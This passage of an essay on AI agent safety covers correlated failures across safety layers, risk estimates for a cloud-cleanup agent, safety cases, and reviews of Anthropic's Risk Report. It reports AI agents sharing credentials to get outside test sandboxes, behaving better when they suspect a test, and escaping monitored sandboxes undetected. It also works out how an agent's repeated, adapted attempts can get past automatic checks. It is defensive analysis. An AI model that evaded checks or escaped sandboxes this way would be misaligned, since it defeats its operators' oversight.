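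Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

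Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the versions had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle between the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Versions from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several of them.

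Supporters of N-version programming objected that stricter development methods would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs, written using a method close to the one their critics recommended, also found that failures weren't independent. They added that faults that look unrelated can make programs fail on the same input, so finding different faults in each program doesn't prove that the programs fail independently.

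The programs in the experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that their result applied to every kind of software. Extra versions did help. A single version failed in 0.0007 of cases on average and a group of three in 0.00004, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

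The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. Versions written by one model seem even less likely to be independent than versions written by 27 students, because they all come from the same training. Asking the model for a different programming language or style might change how the code looks without changing which cases it gets wrong.

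### Models that check models

Similar doubts apply when a company uses one model to guard another. After Buncefield, UK regulators and fuel companies had to decide how much credit to give one worker for checking another. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) describes four levels of dependence. At the lowest, the checker works separately and the check is designed to reveal likely errors. At the highest, there is no good reason to expect the checker to spot a mistake that the first worker missed. Knowing that a check will follow may also make the first worker less careful. If a company can't justify its claim of independence, the guidance allows no credit for the check.

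A reviewing model that shares the agent's training and reads the same text would be near the dependent end of this scale. A different developer's model might help, but only if it can read the relevant limits, and the reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested mostly couldn't.

Methods for training models to behave well can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and judged which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. Three of the methods are relatively easy to add to current training. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI model rates them; and in the last, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

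- AI abilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human ones.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be little easier than doing it.
- The model applies what it learned in training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, which could work even where people can't judge the answers. Both could still fail if training carries over in dangerous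 ways. Dung and Mai also know of no highly capable general system trained through debate.

They argue that research should often favour a method with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the usual ones. The cleanup agent's figures support this, since adding a fourth layer that failed a third of the times it was needed did more good than improving all the existing layers. But their ratings are judgements, which they call highly exploratory, and their table and text sometimes disagree. One method builds up a model's abilities by having a person split hard tasks into easier ones. They rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of this method in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The ratings also show only that a weakness may exist, not how often it would defeat several methods at once, so nobody could use them to estimate a figure like the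 company's 2%.

### An agent that keeps trying

LOPA's formula suits protection layers that are rarely needed. When a layer faces more than one demand a year, engineers generally measure its dangerous failures per hour instead of its probability of failure on demand. At two wrong deletions a year, the cleanup agent is already slightly over that limit. An agent that retries whenever something blocks it could make hundreds of demands in an afternoon.

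Suppose an agent wants to do something outside its authorised scope and has to pass two independent automatic checks, each of which wrongly approves 5% of such requests. Each attempt has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of success. If the attempts are independent too, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^500 ≈ 71%

Real attempts aren't independent. If the agent repeats exactly the same request, a policy program will refuse it every time, so 500 attempts are no more dangerous than one. But an agent can change its request in response to each refusal. If every failed attempt added 0.25 percentage points to the next one's chance of success, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once would exceed 71% after 31 attempts instead of 500.

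OpenAI's agents learned from one another's attempts as well as their own. When they first reached the internet through Artifactory in May, they relied partly on information from their message board. In July, after one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, agents in separate test runs reproduced the technique. They posted a credential they obtained this way, and an agent in another run used it. An analyst who treated each run as an independent attempt would have underestimated the danger.

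Ending a run after a few refusals helps. With a limit of three attempts, the agent in the example would succeed only about 0.75% of the time. But if 700 agents each made three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99.5%. An operator therefore needs to count refusals across all its agents and stop the whole group if many of them are trying the same thing.

### Failure rates for things that change

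Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick because many similar valves have spent years in similar plants, but they still have to check that the data apply to their own equipment and site. Chambers and colleagues found companies using figures from standard databases for similar but not identical equipment, without adjusting for site conditions. One of the IEC's routes to SIL 4 requires extensive experience with the components in a similar environment and enough data on their failures.

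No such record exists for a model that its developer replaces every few months. A model can also fail the first time it receives a certain kind of request, without the wear that often causes a valve to fail, and every copy may fail in the same way. The IEC acknowledges a related problem in conventional safety systems, where engineers can assess many design or specification faults only qualitatively.

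The company could collect its own data by staging wrong deletions in a copy of its cloud account. If a layer caught all of them, the number of tests *n* needed to show with 95% confidence that its PFD is below *p* would be given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

This takes 59 tests for a PFD of 0.05, 299 for 0.01, and nearly 3,000 for 0.001. At two real demands a year, waiting for 59 of them would take about 30 years, and the company would have changed models many times by then.

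A new model can make old results misleading even for a layer that hasn't changed. The policy program's PFD is the share of wrong requests that it lets through, so it depends on which wrong requests the agent makes. If the old model mostly confused machine names and the new one mostly misjudges which experiments have ended, the same program may catch far fewer mistakes. The company would have to rerun its tests after each update, using mistakes typical of the new model.

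The problem is much worse when people need extremely low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that statistical methods can't feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software, and that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates. The company can avoid much of this difficulty because it can run a few hundred tests and survive losing a machine, but a developer that wants to show that a catastrophe is almost impossible can't avoid it.

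### Whether to put a number on the risk

Some researchers still want to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Dung and Mai argue that knowing which weaknesses safety methods share would make such estimates possible, and that developers should be more cautious if the methods are highly correlated. There is a good case for using numbers, because people who avoid them still have to decide how much protection is enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rated the probability of one failure "low but non-zero", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A number at least gives critics something specific to challenge. Similarly, IEC defines safety integrity levels numerically so that engineers can compare designs against an objective target.

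Leveson is sceptical of such estimates. With Knight, she concluded that reliability predictions that assume independence "may be unrealistically optimistic". Her accident theory, STAMP, suggests a deeper objection, because LOPA counts failures of layers and some accidents happen when every part works as designed. For example, if a researcher goes on leave and the agent deletes the experiment after 100 days, the policy program hasn't malfunctioned. An analyst who thought of this case could count it as a failed demand, but the formula wouldn't help anyone find it. Omitted scenarios add nothing to the estimated risk, so a careless analysis can make a system look safer than a thorough one does.

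For catastrophic risks, the sceptics have the better argument at present. A figure such as one in a million would depend almost entirely on assumptions about shared failures that nobody has been able to test. Dung and Mai's advice to be more cautious when methods share weaknesses is still useful without a precise figure.

For ordinary losses, numerical estimates can help if the company varies its assumptions to see which ones matter. Only one of the 15 fuel-storage studies did this. Suppose the shared fault could defeat all three of the company's layers in anywhere from 0% to 5% of demands. The company would then expect to lose between 0.00025 and 0.1 machines a year, a 400-fold difference. At $20,000 a machine, that is $5 to $2,000 a year.

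That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it can still guide a decision. Suppose an exported backup would cost $600 a year and prevent 95% of the remaining losses. It would pay for itself if the shared fault occurred in more than about 1.6% of demands. The company can test whether the rate is that high by staging wrong deletions against all three layers together. If it staged 186 and could recover the machine every time, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.6%. For that result to apply to real deletions, the staged cases would have to include mistakes in the records about as often as real ones do, and the company may not know how often that is until it has checked the records against the machines.

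## Deciding whether an agent may be deployed

Once the company has controls, some test results and a rough estimate of its losses, someone must decide whether the agent may run. Operators in nuclear power and offshore oil justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

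A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent can't delete a production machine". The evidence might be a log of 200 attempted deletions, all of which the cloud service refused. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim, in this case that the 200 attempts covered every route to deletion and that the agent can't obtain another credential. If either statement is false, the claim can be wrong even though the log is accurate. For example, Railway's dashboard would have passed a test of its 48-hour delay even though the programming interface was erasing volumes at once.

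A safety case also lists the conditions it depends on, because it lapses when one of them stops being true. The company could write this one for the cleanup agent, for a year in which it makes at most 1,000 deletions:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete production machines or backups | The cloud service refused every attempt, by every known route | Someone widens the credential, or the service adds a route |
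| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 deletions remove a machine that somebody needs | 3,000 staged deletions without a mistake | The model, its instructions or the kinds of machine change |
| The company can restore at least 99 in 100 machines deleted by mistake | 299 staged mistakes, all noticed and repaired | Backups expire sooner, or a monthly restore fails |
| Any engineer can stop the agent within a minute | A monthly drill | A drill fails |

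The argument is that at most about one of the 1,000 deletions each year will be a mistake, and at most one mistake in 100 will be permanent, so the company should lose no more than one machine a century. The stop switch limits the damage if the other claims are wrong.

The second claim is the weakest because it depends on the testers knowing which machines people need. If they rely on the cloud service's records, a machine created by a researcher who is on leave will look unused to both them and the agent. The agent will delete it, and the testers will mark the deletion as correct. Running 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 wouldn't reveal the problem. The third claim has a similar flaw. Testers always notice the mistakes they staged, but the researcher on leave may not return until after the backup has expired.

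The company could instead ask the creators of 300 machines that the agent proposes to delete, and wait for every answer, including from those who are away. That might take months, and 300 correct choices would support an upper limit of only about 1% on the error rate, or ten mistakes a year. Alternatively, the company could narrow the claim to machines whose creators are at work and have seen the weekly list, and send the rest to a person for approval.

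People who want a system approved can easily miss gaps like this. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this bias, and that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. The criticism seems right, but it applies mainly to how companies produce safety cases, and a written argument at least lets critics look for flaws in it.

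### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the company fixes the answer key and the agent gets all 3,000 staged deletions right. As with the tests of its layers, the company can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because an agent that failed at that rate would get all 3,000 right only about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit when there are no mistakes. If the agent made one mistake, the company would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit.

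The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run each of 100 situations 30 times, they have 3,000 results. But if the situation largely determines what the agent does, they learn little more than they would from 100 trials, which support a limit of about 3%.

Choosing the best of several versions also makes the result misleading. If the team tries 20 versions of the agent, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure is about 64%. If the team corrects the instructions after a failure and reruns the same cases, the result is misleading too, because the instructions have been fitted to those cases. The team should settle on a version first and then test it on new cases.

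Even a perfect test covers only conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 real deletions a year, and 1% of them involve machines that the company moved from another cloud provider and whose records show the wrong dates. If the trials included no such machines and the agent gets half of them wrong, it will make five wrong deletions a year from this cause alone.

### When the model suspects a test

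A trial also differs from real work if the agent can tell that it is a trial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and may behave the same regardless, but an evaluator can't assume so. Suppose the cleanup agent suspected a test in 96% of its 3,000 trials. Only 120 trials would then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If those 120 had no wrong deletions, they would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.5%, or 25 wrong deletions a year instead of one. The company would need to run 75,000 trials to get 3,000 in which the agent suspected nothing.

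Anthropic's own results look much better for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Mythos 5 in 39%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

This could be a real improvement, but the figures also fit a model that is careful mainly when it suspects a test. Such a model might suspect a test in 96% of scenarios and be careful in nearly all of those, but behave exactly like Mythos 5 in the other 4%. The unsuspecting scenarios would add 0.04 × 39% ≈ 1.6 percentage points to its overall rate, which is less than the 3.1% that Anthropic measured. This is only an illustration, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests by different organisations, but it shows that a low average can't rule out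 bad behaviour in the cases that most resemble real use.

Opus 5.5 provides some evidence against that explanation, because its sandbox result is almost as good and it seems less inclined to act on a suspicion of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares scores from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal state. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

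A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public project. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

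When an agent suspects it is being tested, bad results should carry more weight than good ones. Misbehavior shows that the agent can misbehave, and its belief that nothing was real does little to excuse it if the agent forms that belief carelessly. Good behavior under the same suspicion shows less about how the agent will behave once deployed.

The company can reduce the problem by replaying its own past jobs, which give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than invented jobs do. It can also base more of its case for deployment on controls that work regardless of what the agent believes. For example, the cloud service will reject a request to delete search-04 made with a credential for search-test-04.

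### Anthropic's case and METR's review

This decision is harder for the companies that build the most capable models, because some of the harms they worry about would be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case. It argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, using eight numbered claims about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model.

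The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on it. Anthropic had not seen its models carry out serious hidden sabotage, but this is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this isn't an independent check because the assessment is about Claude models.

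Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

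People can agree that a model is safe while disagreeing about much of the argument, and which argument is right affects how long the conclusion holds. If the model is safe because it was trained well, a more capable model trained in the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next model will need a new safety argument.

AISI's December results suggest that the older argument is already weakening. In a simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, researchers told models to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex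 actions. The 45% figure measures how well the model could hide an escape when told to attempt one, whereas the earlier 3.1% figure measures how often it strayed without being told to. A developer whose case relies on models being unable to hide their actions has to track how well they can hide them, even while the rate of unprompted straying is falling.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR responded to the company's comments only with minor wording changes, clarifications and a change to part of its methodology.

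METR had better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such criticism can improve a case, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, along with an updated review in which it expected changes to the report.

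### Reviewers who can refuse

The British offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator be required to show a regulator how it had identified and controlled its major hazards. An operator in British waters can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and get the regulator to accept it again before making a material change.

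British nuclear site licences require operators to review their safety cases periodically, usually every ten years, and to classify each proposed modification by how much it could affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can require operators to get its agreement before starting a significant modification. Operators also have their own assessors, independent of the team that wrote the safety case, who review it before the regulator does.

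METR has no comparable power. Its October review came three months after the date the report covers, while the models were in use, and METR couldn't have stopped Anthropic from using them. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It has since given some METR staff broader access without that veto, but a critical review still doesn't oblige the company to pause anything.

The regulators have advantages that new legislation alone couldn't give METR. Engineers know how gas burns and how steel cracks, and an oil platform stays much the same for years. METR has to judge evidence about systems that their developers can't fully explain, and a year-long review would cover models the company had already replaced. These are reasons to make AI reviews narrower and faster, but not to let the company under review decide whether the public may read the result.

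### Changes that reopen the decision

The last column of the cleanup agent's safety case lists possible changes, and somebody has to notice when one happens. The US process safety rule for chemical plants covers this under "management of change". Before altering a process, an employer must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who authorised it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one.

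A new model is almost never a replacement in kind, even if it fits the same harness and scores higher on every benchmark, because it may make different mistakes or react differently to a refusal. AISI allowed internet access by default for older models, but after newer models misused it, AISI began requiring evaluators to justify it each time.

| Change to the cleanup agent | What the company should redo |
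|---|---|
| A new model, or a major update to the old one | The staged deletions, with new cases, and the tests of the layers together |
| A new tool, such as one that resizes disks | The hazard analysis for that command, then the whole approval |
| A credential that reaches more machines or allows more operations | The whole approval |
| A shorter wait or earlier expiry of backups | The claim about restoring machines |
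| Reworded instructions | A smaller set of staged deletions |
| A security patch that leaves the harness's behaviour alone | A check that the policy program still refuses what it should |

Permissions deserve the strictest treatment because they limit the harm any mistake can do. Approving a new tool on its own can also miss risks that arise when an agent combines it with other tools. A tool that reads billing data and another that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can send billing data to a stranger.

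The company needs to know when the model changes. If it calls a hosted model under a general name, the provider may replace the model behind that name overnight. The company should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and have the harness stop the agent if the reported version changes.

Other changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. The agent's memory fills up, engineers start using a new kind of machine, or the people who read the weekly list grow careless. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour in evaluations and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time. The company can't wait for more research on this, so it should set an end date for its approval. A year is reasonable for a system that makes three deletions a day, provided any near miss also triggers a review.

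Repeating the whole approval for every update would tempt people to skip it. US medical device regulation offers a compromise, which Mirto and colleagues also discuss. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it expects to modify an AI-enabled device and how it will test each modification. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The company could also agree in advance that a new model may take over after 3,000 clean staged deletions and a month in which it only proposes deletions. A model that also needed wider permissions would fall outside the plan.

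### What guidance and law ask of deployers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It treats uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit or managing safety in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Article 26 requires deployers of those systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

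These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The cleanup agent probably wouldn't be covered even then, because deleting a software company's test machines isn't a listed use.

The Act has its own form of management of change. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start do not require a new one. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns a general agent to a high-risk use. If the company gave its agent access to personnel files and asked it to rank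 job applicants, the company could go from having almost no duties under the Act to having the heaviest set.

The broadest guidance on agents is voluntary. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, set out ten principles drawn from developers' practices and from rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. Three concern design: least privilege, traceable identity and auditable records. Three apply before deployment, when an operator should validate the agent, test it against attacks and check that it remains stable among other agents. The other four apply while the agent runs, when people should be able to monitor it, interrupt it, understand what it is doing and oversee it.

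The cleanup agent's safety case covers most of this list. It has little on attacks or other agents, and Bengio and colleagues consider multi-agent systems one of the less settled areas. They also point out that responsibility is spread among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. PocketOS and Railway, for example, disagreed about who should have prevented a deletion. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but companies lacked the incentives and accountability to use them.

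National cybersecurity agencies have concentrated on making organisations harder to attack. According to AISI, the heads of the agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have jointly called for action, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued guidance on preparing for more capable AI. AISI urges organisations to make security a board responsibility, require basic protections from their suppliers and be careful with third-party code. This advice also matters to anyone deploying an agent, because an agent that acts against its operator's intent can exploit the same weaknesses as an intruder.

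None of this requires the company to show its safety case to anyone. It can still copy the nuclear operators by having an engineer outside the platform team look for flaws in the case and letting that engineer refuse approval. The head of engineering, who wants the lower cloud bill, shouldn't be able to overrule a refusal without recording the reason and an end date for the override.
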